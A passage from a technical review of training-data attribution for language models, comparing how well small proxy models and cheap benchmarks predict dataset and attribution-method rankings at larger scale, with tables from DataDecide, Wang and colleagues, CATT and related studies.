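½ ‖y − Mw‖² + λ Σ |wᵢ|,

where y holds the changes in loss, M records which examples are in which subsets, w holds the examples' scores, and λ controls how many scores end up at zero.

The models had 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters and trained on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens. At each size, Dagli and colleagues used 256 subsets and 500 queries. AirRep, LoGra and GTE are the methods from the fine-tuning comparison, and TF-IDF measures word overlap:

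| Method | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | – |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| TF-IDF | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |

The methods rank in the same order at the three smaller model sizes, but at the largest, 1.38 billion parameters, GTE ranks above LoGra. AirRep needed too much computation to finish at that size.

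Every method in the table scored about 13% higher at 537 million parameters than at 286 million, even TF-IDF, which doesn't use the language model. The increase is therefore probably due to a difference in the ground truth at the two sizes rather than to better attribution. Scores would rise this way if noise from random seeds lowered them less at the larger size.

That ground truth may not closely resemble full pretraining. One full run of the largest model takes 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about four days on one H100 GPU at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Training 256 copies on random halves of the data would take about a year and a half on that GPU. Dagli and colleagues ran their experiments on a machine with a single H100, so they probably trained the subset models for much less time. If those models started from a shared checkpoint, the LDS would be closer to a test of further training than of pretraining.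 The LDS also favors STRIDE because it tests only sums, and STRIDE's training rewards corrections whose effects add up across examples.

Dagli and colleagues have released the losses behind these scores, so other researchers can test new methods without retraining the models. If the four model sizes were trained on the same subsets, researchers could also use the losses to check directly whether a 286-million-parameter model ranks random subsets in the same order as one with 1.38 billion parameters.

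## When small runs rank datasets wrongly

The most systematic comparisons of small and larger models involve whole datasets rather than single documents. Before a large run, developers usually choose pretraining data by training small models on each candidate dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues treat attribution and dataset selection as two uses of the same proxies. Both depend on a small model ranking training sets in nearly the same order as the target model.

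Small runs that rank whole datasets correctly may still fail at attribution, which requires finer comparisons, often between two random halves of one dataset. Failures with whole datasets don't necessarily carry over either, because some happen when two datasets need different training settings, and two random halves of the same dataset normally need the same ones.

### Twenty-five datasets at fourteen sizes

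For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained 1,050 language models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes and three seeds. The datasets include well-known ones such as C4, Dolma and FineWeb, and versions that the researchers filtered, mixed, or stripped of a source such as code or Reddit. The models range from about 4 million to about 1.2 billion parameters. The largest serve as the target models and train on 100 billion tokens. Every full run uses about 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla amount.

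To grade a prediction, they use decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = pairs of datasets in the right order / all pairs of datasets.

The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, and random guessing ranks about half of them correctly. The correct ranking is by the target models' accuracy on 10 multiple-choice tests, averaged over the tests and three seeds. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau equals 2 × decision accuracy − 1, where decision accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly.

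The simplest way to predict how datasets will rank at the target size is to train one small model on each and assume that the ranking stays the same. With 150-million-parameter models, this orders about 80% of the 300 dataset pairs correctly, and each small run uses about 2% of the compute of a target run. Decision accuracy, the share of pairs ordered correctly, rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. A partly trained larger model does about as well as a fully trained smaller one given the same compute.

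Seed noise probably causes some of the errors. At the target size, a model's accuracy on a test can vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. Suppose one dataset is truly better than another by one point, and the standard deviation is also one point. Comparing a single run on each dataset would give the right order 76% of the time, even at the target size. Three runs on each would raise this to 89%, so the reference ranking itself probably contains mistakes.

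Decision accuracy also gives a near-tie as much weight as a large gap. Getting 60 pairs wrong matters little if the datasets in each pair are almost equally good.

Other errors come from crossovers, in which one dataset is better for small models and another is better for large ones. Ranking at a single size can't predict a crossover, but a scaling law might. Magnusson and colleagues fitted one to each dataset in two steps, first predicting the loss L from the compute C and then the accuracy from the loss:

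L(C) = A / C^α + E,

accuracy(L) = a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

The other letters are constants fitted to the smaller models' results. The first curve falls towards a minimum loss E, and the second is S-shaped.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, and none made better decisions than ranking at one size with the same compute. The better versions missed the target models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, even when fitted to every size except the target. That fit takes nearly 80% as much compute as training the target model. A 3-point error doesn't change the ranking if it is the same for both datasets being compared, but otherwise it can easily reverse their order. The datasets' trends often crossed, though the researchers found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise.

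### Which tests small models can predict

Decision accuracy varies greatly between tests. Small models predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with 100,000 times less compute than the target models. Predicting the ranking on HellaSwag takes much more compute than on ARC Easy. SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, is hard to predict at every size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, decisions were hardly better than chance until the researchers used partly trained versions of the target models.

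Small runs can rank datasets wrongly partly because of a high noise-to-signal ratio, which also lowers an LDS. A test is easier to predict if its scores vary little between seeds or widely between datasets.

Changing the measure can improve this ratio. Even when a small model's accuracy is no better than chance, the probability it gives to the correct answer varies with the training data. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked datasets by this probability, they correctly predicted the better dataset in more than 80% of pairs on several tests, including HellaSwag and two code-writing tests. This took 0.01% of the target compute, roughly what their 10-million-parameter model needs. When they ranked by accuracy instead, their predictions on the code-writing tests were close to chance.

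For small models trained with more than about a tenth of the target compute, however, accuracy tends to predict better than raw probability. On two mathematics tests, the small models' probabilities predicted the target models' accuracy poorly, but predicted the target models' probabilities with a decision accuracy above 80%.

This mostly helps attribution, since researchers usually measure the effect on a query as a change in loss, which is also continuous. But the mathematics tests suggest that a proxy can predict the loss well and still predict poorly whether the target model answers correctly. An auditor investigating a wrong answer may care about both loss and correctness.

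### A small change in the learning rate

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object to the usual practice of training on every dataset with the same settings. They found that a small change in learning rate can reverse the ranking of two datasets, even when model size stays the same.

Wang and colleagues' main example compares DCLM, a large collection of web text, with a version that filters repetitive documents more strictly. For instance, the stricter filter lowers the limit on repeated ten-word phrases from 10% of a document's characters to 3%. They trained GPT-2 small on each dataset at two similar learning rates, both plausible for this model. DCLM gave a lower loss and a higher average accuracy on five tests at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the higher rate. They suggest that the more repetitive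 dataset favours a lower learning rate.

Using the same learning rate for every dataset can also produce a wrong ranking at the target size. In one experiment, Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, was trained on six mixtures of web text that a simple language model had rated for similarity to Wikipedia. At a learning rate of 0.003, the best mixture was 70% better-rated text and 30% worst-rated text. When each mixture was trained at its own best learning rate, a 50:50 mixture had a loss more than 0.05 lower than that mixture's.

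A single step of gradient descent shows how the order can flip. With learning rate η, the change in the validation loss (the loss on held-out text) is approximately

−η a + ½ η² b,

where a = ∇L_valᵀ∇L_train and b = ∇L_trainᵀ H ∇L_train.

L_val is the validation loss, L_train is the training loss on the dataset, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. The first-order term measures how well the training gradient aligns with the validation gradient. The second-order term describes how curvature reduces the benefit of a longer step. The tail-patch score has the same expansion, with a document in place of the dataset.

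Suppose dataset A has a = 2 and b = 10, and dataset B has a = 1.5 and b = 5. These are the changes in validation loss after one step:

| Learning rate | Dataset A | Dataset B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0195 | −0.0148 | A |
| 0.1 | −0.150 | −0.125 | A |
| 0.3 | −0.150 | −0.225 | B |
| Best for each dataset | −0.200 (at 0.2) | −0.225 (at 0.3) | B |

A's gradient points in a better direction, so A wins when the steps are short. It also runs into stronger curvature, which costs more as the steps get longer. The order changes at

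η = 2(a_A − a_B) / (b_A − b_B) = 2 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.2.

### Training proxies with a very small learning rate

Wang and colleagues recommend training proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which for language models means about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. The second-order term contains the square of the learning rate, so at low rates it shrinks faster than the first-order term and has little effect on the ranking.

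The experiments covered 23 datasets: 10 mixtures from the Pile, three standard web collections, six mixtures of better- and worse-rated web text, and four versions of DCLM with stricter filters. The proxies were GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and OPT-125M. The target models' learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights during training) were tuned separately for each dataset. The full grid has 72 combinations. The whole project took more than 20,000 training runs.

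With GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) as the target, the dataset rankings from proxies trained at standard learning rates had a Spearman correlation of less than 0.75 with the target's ranking. The correlation was above 0.92 for all three proxies when the learning rate was below 10⁻⁴. GPT-2 small's ranking also had a correlation above 0.95 with that of a tuned Pythia-1B, but the correlation was much weaker at the standard rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

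The paper gives two different rates for the Pythia-1B result, 10⁻⁵ in the main text and 10⁻⁶ in the plot's caption. It isn't clear which is right, but the conclusion probably doesn't depend on it, because both rates are in the recommended range and Pythia-70M achieved correlations above 0.95 with GPT-2 large at both.

The example with datasets A and B shows a weakness in the argument for the remedy. A ranks higher at a very small learning rate, but B ranks higher when each dataset has its own best rate. So the one-step argument explains why rankings flip, but not why the ranking at a very small rate should match the tuned one. After one step at its best rate, a dataset's improvement is a² / (2b), which depends on the curvature as well as the gradients.

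Wang and colleagues therefore also prove a theorem about random-feature models. These are networks with two layers, in which the first layer keeps its random weights and only the second layer learns. Suppose that the best achievable validation losses on two datasets differ. The theorem establishes that a sufficiently wide network, trained for enough steps, will put the datasets in the same order as those best losses if its learning rate satisfies

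c₀ / T ≤ η ≤ min(αBm, η_max),

where T is the number of steps, B is the batch size, m is the width of the network, and c₀, α and η_max are constants. The best achievable loss is the one that an infinitely wide network would reach after fitting the dataset's correct answers exactly.

The lower limit requires the learning rate times the number of steps to be large enough for the network to come close to its final solution. The theorem is thus about slow but nearly complete training, and it doesn't conflict with the one-step example. It doesn't describe a language model trained at 10⁻⁶ for the usual number of steps, since Wang and colleagues say convergence at such rates is too slow for complete training to be practical. The theorem also assumes that each input has exactly one correct answer, whereas a sentence in real text can continue in many ways.

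The experiments are better evidence. Across the 23 datasets, GPT-2 small's loss at a tiny learning rate correlated strongly with its loss after tuning. Wang and colleagues also summed the first-order terms over the first 2,000 training steps. At small learning rates, the sums for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large had a correlation above 0.98. GPT-2 small's sums still had a correlation of about 0.88 with the tuned target ranking at learning rates so high that the correlation for its actual losses fell below 0.4. Gradient alignment therefore seems to contain information about a dataset that lasts beyond the first few steps.

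The choice of validation text may have made the task easier. Wang and colleagues measured loss on the Pile, and 10 of the 23 datasets are mixtures from the Pile. After training at a tiny learning rate, a model's loss mostly reflects how closely the training text resembles the validation text, which may be enough to separate Pile mixtures from ordinary web text. However, the lower learning rate also improved the rankings on nearly all the separate tests, so the choice of validation text can't explain the whole result.

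At low learning rates, the rankings also vary less between seeds and settle early. For Pythia-70M, 3,000 of the 11,000 training steps were enough for a correlation above 0.95. Batch size and weight decay mattered much less than the learning rate.

### What counts as a correct prediction

The two projects grade proxies against different target models:

| | Magnusson and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
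|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 25 | 23 |
| Largest target model | 1.2 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1 billion parameters, about 20 billion tokens |
| Target model's settings | The same for every dataset | Tuned for each dataset |
| Main measure | Accuracy on 10 tests | Loss on the Pile |

The two projects' results for standard proxies are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Magnusson and colleagues call a decision accuracy of 80% a strong baseline, while Wang and colleagues consider Spearman correlations below 0.75 poor. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.75 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 78%, and 0.95 to about 90%. The datasets and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but in both projects standard proxies seem to rank a fifth or more of the pairs wrongly.

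The larger disagreement is about which ranking is correct, and that depends on how the developer sets the learning rate. In the one-step example, if the developer always uses a rate of 0.1, dataset A gives the better target model, and a proxy that ranks A higher is correct. If the developer tunes the rate for each dataset, B gives the better model and the same proxy is wrong.

Wang and colleagues argue that tuning reflects real practice, because people who train a large model adjust its settings to the chosen data. They warn that conclusions from *DataDecide* may therefore depend on its particular settings. This is a good objection when the goal is to choose a dataset, since a dataset shouldn't rank lower just because the experiment used a learning rate that suited it badly.

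For attribution, fixed settings are usually the better choice. An auditor who asks what a model would have done without a certain document wants to change only that document, and removing one document out of billions is no reason to choose a new learning rate. The LDS normally keeps the settings fixed too, and random halves of one dataset contain about the same amount of repetition, so reversals like the one that affected DCLM should be less common.

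Training proxies at a tiny learning rate could also bias a comparison of attribution methods. When the first-order term dominates, each document's effect depends mostly on how well its gradient matches the query's gradient, which is what the simplest gradient methods compute. These methods could then get a high LDS on the proxy and a much lower one on a target model trained at a normal rate. Researchers who use proxies for attribution ground truth would probably do better to keep the proxy's settings realistic and average over more seeds.

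### Reversals that better settings may not fix

Some rankings change with model size because the models use the data differently. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compares repetition counts for models trained on a limited amount of Wikipedia-derived text. With 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24, but with 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139. The smaller model, at less than half the size of the larger one, was therefore too small a proxy to rank the two counts correctly.

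Filtering may cause a similar reversal. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares filtered and unfiltered versions of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, when text is limited and compute is plentiful. Filters that help small models do worse than no filter once models are large enough and train for long enough. The compute at which this happens depends predictably on the amount of available text. A developer who tested only small models would throw away text that a larger model could have used.

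Not every experiment shows such a trend. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) varied the share of documents that a quality filter keeps, across several model sizes and training lengths. After the researchers accounted for noise, the best share showed no clear trend with compute. They suggest that a study from around the same time reached a different conclusion because it relied on extrapolation.

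If the reversals are real, attribution scores for repeated or low-quality documents may be among the least reliable when computed on a small proxy model and applied to a larger one. A small model may still benefit from the thirtieth copy of a passage when a larger one has nothing left to learn from it. The experiments compare whole datasets, though, and don't measure the effect of individual copies.

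### Target models above 1 billion parameters

Neither of the two large comparisons includes a target model much above 1 billion parameters, and most later tests have the same limit. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), for example, reuses the *DataDecide* models, with proxies of 4 to 90 million parameters and the same 1-billion-parameter targets.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, tested small proxy models for deciding how much text to take from each of 24 topics. Mixture rankings from proxies with at least 15 million parameters had a Spearman correlation of about 0.89 with rankings from 1-billion-parameter models, while proxies with 1 million parameters reached only 0.73. The team used this method to develop Olmo 3, whose models have 7 and 32 billion parameters. The finished models can't show whether the chosen mixture was better than the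 rejected ones, because that would require training other models of the same size on the rejected mixtures.

Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, tested larger models but compared fewer datasets. They measure how well a small model predicts the written reasoning of a much stronger model, giving more weight to tokens the stronger model was confident about. On the 25 *DataDecide* datasets, this measure reached 80.8% decision accuracy for two tests, with at least 100 times less compute than the best earlier measure. For 7-billion-parameter targets, they added only one dataset to the one they already had, because more trillion-token runs were too expensive. Their experiments with 13 and 32 billion parameters varied the amount of training text but not its source, so they don't test whether proxies rank datasets correctly.

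*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares seven ways of selecting fine-tuning examples on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on the smaller model put 17 of the 21 pairs in the same order as scores on the larger one, a decision accuracy of 81%. The top two were reversed, but their scores on the larger model differed by only 0.02 points. A more serious error was that the selection ranked third on the smaller model came fifth on the larger one. With only seven selections and no pretraining, this is weak evidence about pretraining data, and the researchers still advise checking the results on the larger model.

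A proper test at 7 billion parameters would take a lot of compute but is possible. Training on all 25 *DataDecide* datasets with three seeds and 100 tokens per parameter would take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4.

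## Whether a ranking of attribution methods holds at full scale

Nobody can retrain a very large model often enough to compare attribution methods on it, so developers rely on cheaper tests. They assume that if method A beats method B on the substitute, A is also better for the target model. That follows only if four things are true:

- On models small enough to retrain, the substitute and retraining agree about which method is better.
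- They would still agree if the model were much larger.
- A result on fine-tuning data also applies to pretraining data.
- The methods keep their order, even if their scores change.

The developer doesn't need A's exact score to carry over, only its lead. But the lead has to survive several changes at once.

### The gap in model size

Researchers have checked attribution by retraining only on models much smaller than the largest ones they apply it to:

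| Study | Largest model checked by retraining | Training stage | Retraining runs | Largest model in any use of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | None | – | 0 | 52B |
| Chang and colleagues | None | – | 0 | 8B |
| Li and colleagues | 124M | Fine-tuning | 2,550 | 70B |
| Liu and colleagues | 7B | 16 steps of further training | 50 | 110B |
| Quirke and colleagues | 124M, and 7B with LoRA | Fine-tuning | 400, and a few | 7B |
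| Sun and colleagues | 7B | Fine-tuning | Over 10,000, mostly at 0.5B | 7B |
| *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* | 300M | Fine-tuning | About 260 | 4B |
| Vary and colleagues | 124M | Fine-tuning | 8,000 | 124M |
| Dagli and colleagues | 1.38B | Pretraining, probably shortened | 256 | 1.38B |
| Min and colleagues | 50M | Pretraining | At least 50 | 1B |
| Lee and colleagues | 86M | Pretraining | 24 | 152M |

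Li and colleagues tested their method, LoRIF, with thorough retraining at 124 million parameters and with a tail-patch test at 70 billion, a model more than 500 times larger. The checks at 7 billion parameters all use fine-tuning or a few steps of further training. For pretraining, the largest retrained models have 1.38 billion parameters.

The 110-billion-parameter entry tests only speed and memory. Liu and colleagues scored 512 sequences against four queries and did not check the accuracy of the scores. With EK-FAC, their library handled 5.6 sequences per second on four GPUs. At that rate, scoring a corpus of 2 trillion tokens would take four GPUs about 22 years.

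### A controlled benchmark with invented facts

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduces the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), a retrieval test on facts that a model can only have learned in fine-tuning. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5-4B. In one task, each made-up function returns the same made-up token for any input. In the other, a rule sends items such as suitcases to one of two queues based on one of their four properties. If N training documents support a fact, a method's recall is the share of them that it ranks in its top N.

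The benchmark changes one property of the data at a time. On the function task, increasing the number of documents per fact from one to 50 lowered TRAK's recall from 0.88 to 0.07 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. The benchmark then adds distractors, single lines with the same wording as the query and the right answer, but about a different function. With these, TRAK's recall fell to zero and EK-FAC's to an average of 0.06. BM25, which only matches words, still averaged 0.96 because each function's name is unique.

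They tried two changes to the gradient methods. The first replaces the usual loss on a token, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p / (1 − p))).

With the usual loss, a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence has only 1% of the gradient it would have with log-odds. So once the model has learned a fact, the token that states it hardly affects the document's score.

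The second change concerns how token scores combine into a document score. The usual score averages over all tokens, so a few relevant ones can get lost among hundreds of irrelevant ones. The alternative averages only the 10 highest. These are the recalls with each combination, averaged over the number of documents per fact:

| Task | Method | Usual loss, all tokens | Usual loss, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
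|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Plain gradient product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | Plain gradient product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Rules | Plain gradient product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

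The log-odds loss alone almost solves the function task when there are no distractors. When they are added, both changes seem necessary, but part of the problem is document length. Averaging over all tokens favours the distractors (about 12 tokens) over the real documents (more than 200). Summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them raises the plain gradient product's recall from 0.05 to 0.85.

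EK-FAC's large lead over the plain gradient product on the function task also disappears with the log-odds loss. A benchmark that used only the usual loss would have seemed to show an advantage from EK-FAC's curvature calculation, even though a simpler method can perform as well.

The benchmark doesn't show whether these conclusions hold across model sizes, because every model in it has 4 billion parameters. The researchers did vary the number of facts (25, 50 or 100), and they report that this mattered less than the number of documents per fact or the distractors. But with the usual loss and 10 documents per fact, EK-FAC's recall on the function task was 0.67 for 50 facts and 0.22 for 100. With both changes, recall was 1.00 for both 50 and 100 facts.

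### Retrieval and retraining on the same model

The same researchers also compared retrieval with retraining, using mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 1.56 million examples from Wikipedia abstracts, with labels showing which examples state each fact, and picked 50 facts that it had learned. Each method then chose 11,522 examples to remove, which is the number of examples that state any of the 50 facts. The researchers retrained the model without them, usually with eight seeds, and measured how far its accuracy on the 50 facts fell:

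| Examples removed | Share of the labelled sources removed | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled sources | 100% | 9 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| EK-FAC, usual loss | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 |
| TRAK, original version | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| Plain gradient product, usual loss | 8% | 7 |
| Plain gradient product, log-odds | 17% | 22 |

BM25 would rank far ahead of every gradient method on a retrieval test, but it ranks behind EK-FAC and all three log-odds versions when the methods are tested by retraining. Removing every example labeled as stating the facts does less damage than removing the examples BM25 ranks highest, so these labels are a poor guide to what the model depends on.

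The two tests agree closely among the gradient methods, though. Apart from one tie in the retrieval column, a method that finds more of the labelled sources also causes a larger fall in accuracy. Retrieval, like the tail-patch score, therefore seems better for comparing gradient methods with one another than with other kinds of methods.

A method can do well in a removal test partly by damaging a broader skill. Retraining without the examples chosen by EK-FAC with log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind, by 15 points, while removing all the labelled sources lowered it by only 1 point. Some of the examples EK-FAC chose probably taught the model a general pattern, such as answering a question about a birthplace with a city, rather than one particular fact.

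Seed noise also affects the baseline. Models retrained on the complete data answered only 86% of the 50 facts correctly, because the researchers had chosen facts that one run got right. They measured each drop in accuracy from that 86%. Measuring from 100% would have added 14 points to every method's result, more than the drop from removing every labelled source.

### What changes as models grow

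In 2023, Grosse and colleagues found that a model's most influential training sequences change with its size. At 810 million parameters, the top sequences often shared short runs of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. At 52 billion, they were more often related to the query by theme or kind of reasoning.

Translated queries gave a clearer comparison between model sizes. Grosse and colleagues took the 10 most influential English sequences for a query, then measured their influence on the same query in Korean and Turkish. This influence grew with model size, and for the smallest model it almost vanished on two of the queries.

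If this pattern is right, scores from a small proxy would miss some of the documents that matter most to a large model. An English essay that shapes a 52-billion-parameter model's answers in Korean might score near zero with an 810-million-parameter proxy. The ranking of methods could also shift, because word matching would do better on small models than on large ones. Dagli and colleagues' results show a faint sign of this. GTE, which compares texts by meaning, overtook the gradient method LoGra at the largest of four sizes, though a single change of order could easily have another cause.

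The evidence for the pattern comes from EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues hadn't checked on any of the larger models, so some of the apparent change could come from the method working differently on them. I would be surprised if all of it did, since larger models are generally better at applying what they learn across languages, but retraining hasn't confirmed this.

Besides the results on image networks, some evidence from language models suggests that attribution scores carry over to larger models. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment on toxic text by Zachary Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC with a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxic output by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the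 model noticeably worse at ordinary text.

Scoring individual tokens worked much better. Penalizing dense clusters of high-scoring tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Tokens chosen with the 160-million-parameter model also worked for the larger ones.

This is encouraging because it involves pretraining and a real change in the models' behaviour. But toxicity is a fairly obvious property of text, and a small model can probably detect it about as well as a larger one. The larger models also trained on the same text that the small one had scored. Finally, the experiment shows only that one method's selections carry over, not that a ranking of several methods does.

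### From memorized documents to a single pass

Fine-tuning benchmarks often repeat their data many times. In CATT, fine-tuning used each document between 4 and 200 times, which damaged the model's general abilities. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, three of the fine-tuned models scored 16 to 30 percentage points below the original model's 49.5%.

Memorization also explains much of what the benchmark found. In the version with distractors, 1 − p averaged below 0.01 for the documents that stated the facts and nearly 0.2 for the distractors. TRAK multiplies each document's score by 1 − p, so the distractors got at least 19 times as much weight. Dropping this factor raised TRAK's average recall from zero to 0.24.

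A model pretrained on most documents only once memorizes far fewer of them, so the log-odds loss would probably help less there. It could even hurt, because it also gives more weight to commas and other tokens that are easy to predict from grammar alone. The mT5 results don't settle this, since that model was trained on its data about five times over. Using them to justify the log-odds loss for pretraining data is a reasonable guess, but it needs to be tested on data the model has seen only once.

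MAGIC's LDS was nearly perfect for fine-tuning but only about 0.2 for full pretraining runs. Other methods also score low on pretraining data, so this drop doesn't show that MAGIC is worse than they are. But its large lead in fine-tuning tests is little help in choosing a method for pretraining.

### Whether the order survives

Researchers sometimes accept that scores from small models are too high or too low but still expect the methods to rank in the same order at full scale. How safe this assumption is depends on the kinds of mistakes the methods make.

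Suppose method A's predictions have a correlation of 0.46 with a small proxy's outputs, method B's have a correlation of 0.26, and the proxy's outputs have a correlation of r with the target model's. A method whose correlation with the proxy is s can have a correlation with the target anywhere in the range r × s ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)), so A is certain to stay ahead only if r is above 0.994. If the methods' errors are unrelated to the differences between the two models, A stays ahead for any positive r, but real methods fall somewhere between this case and the worst case.

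Liu and colleagues report scores for seven methods, counting different versions separately, on both GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which allows a rare comparison of rankings across model sizes. Of the 21 pairs of methods, 11 are in the opposite order on the larger model, so the ranking on GPT-2 predicts the ranking on Qwen2.5-1.5B no better than chance.

Six of the 11 reversals involve SOURCE, which had the highest score of the seven methods on GPT-2, at 0.773, and the lowest on Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 0.275. The other five are between methods whose GPT-2 scores were within 0.035 of each other, and differences that small could easily be noise with only 50 removed sequences. Apart from SOURCE, no methods with a larger gap on GPT-2 switched order.

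The models also come from different families, and each has only one seed. SOURCE may have done badly because of something specific to Qwen or to the software, rather than because of the model's size. Still, a developer who picked the best of these seven methods on GPT-2 would have ended up with the worst one at 1.5 billion parameters.

Compression is a more systematic reason for the order to change. On GPT-2, EK-FAC scored slightly higher with compressed gradients than with full ones (0.699 vs. 0.664), but on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model it scored clearly lower with compression (0.303 vs. 0.402). The compressed version reduces the gradient of every weight matrix to 64 × 64 numbers. That is about 0.7% of the entries for a 768 × 768 matrix in GPT-2, but only 0.02% for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a typical size in a 7-billion-parameter model. A compressed size that loses nothing important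 on a small model can therefore be too coarse for a large one.

Some of the best methods also have to be left out before the comparison reaches full scale. Full-gradient AdamW-influence and MAGIC scored highest on GPT-2, but neither fit in the GPU's memory at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, SOURCE needed more than the available terabyte of disk space. For a large model, researchers usually have to choose between approximations, and results for the exact versions don't show which approximation is best.

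The order can change even without a larger model. In the mT5 experiment, removing the training examples selected by BM25 did more damage than removing those selected by the original TRAK, but much less than removing those selected by TRAK with log-odds. Park and colleagues had earlier found the original TRAK ahead of BM25 on the same dataset, but they averaged over ten models instead of using one. A claim that TRAK beats BM25 therefore has to specify the loss, the amount of compression and the number of models before it can be applied to a large model.

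### Judging attribution by its use

Matlin and colleagues propose a different standard in a position paper that reports no new experiments. They argue that developers should use attribution to decide what to train on next, and that researchers should judge attribution methods by whether those decisions are good.

A document's past value to a model can differ from its future value. A document that helped a model learn addition may be useless once the model has learned it, while a text on algebra may become useful only then. Even with perfectly accurate attribution of past training, a developer would not know which documents to add to the training data.

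They also want the developer to work out what the influential documents have in common and turn that into a rule for choosing new text, because a ranked list of documents applies only to the run that produced it. For example, if the documents that most improve mathematical reasoning explain each step, the rule might favour such explanations in any future corpus.

In the proposed test, researchers use attribution on one pool of text to find a rule for selecting text. They then apply the rule to a separate pool and compare the resulting model with models trained on text chosen by simpler methods, such as quality classifiers. Every method gets the same total compute, including the compute used to find the rule. An illustrative version uses 10 billion tokens for the first pool and 20 billion for the second. Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if rules from attribution don't beat the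 simpler methods.

This test is demanding because it counts the compute used to find the rule. When Khaddaj and colleagues selected text for a 760-million-parameter model, computing scores with their smallest proxy took about six times as much compute as training the model itself. With a simpler method, that compute could have gone into more training. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, computing the same scores would add only about 0.5% to the training compute, so attribution is much more likely to be worth its compute in large runs.

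Counterfactual accuracy still needs testing, mainly because a useful selection of data doesn't show that the attribution behind it was right. A selection rule may work because it happens to favour cleaner text. If it fails, either the idea about the data or the attribution scores could be wrong. Matlin and colleagues suggest retraining small models to separate these two explanations, so their standard still needs retraining as ground truth.

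Data selection also distinguishes poorly between attribution methods. In DATE-LM's pretraining task, the methods' results were too close to rank reliably.

A large practical advantage of usefulness is that researchers could test it at full scale. Comparing two selections of text for a 7-billion-parameter model takes two pretraining runs, or six with three seeds each, instead of the equivalent of 250 for a standard LDS. This test is more relevant to a developer choosing data than an LDS on GPT-2. It doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether a particular document caused a harmful answer, because finding that a selection rule improves a later model doesn't establish what caused the earlier model's behaviour.
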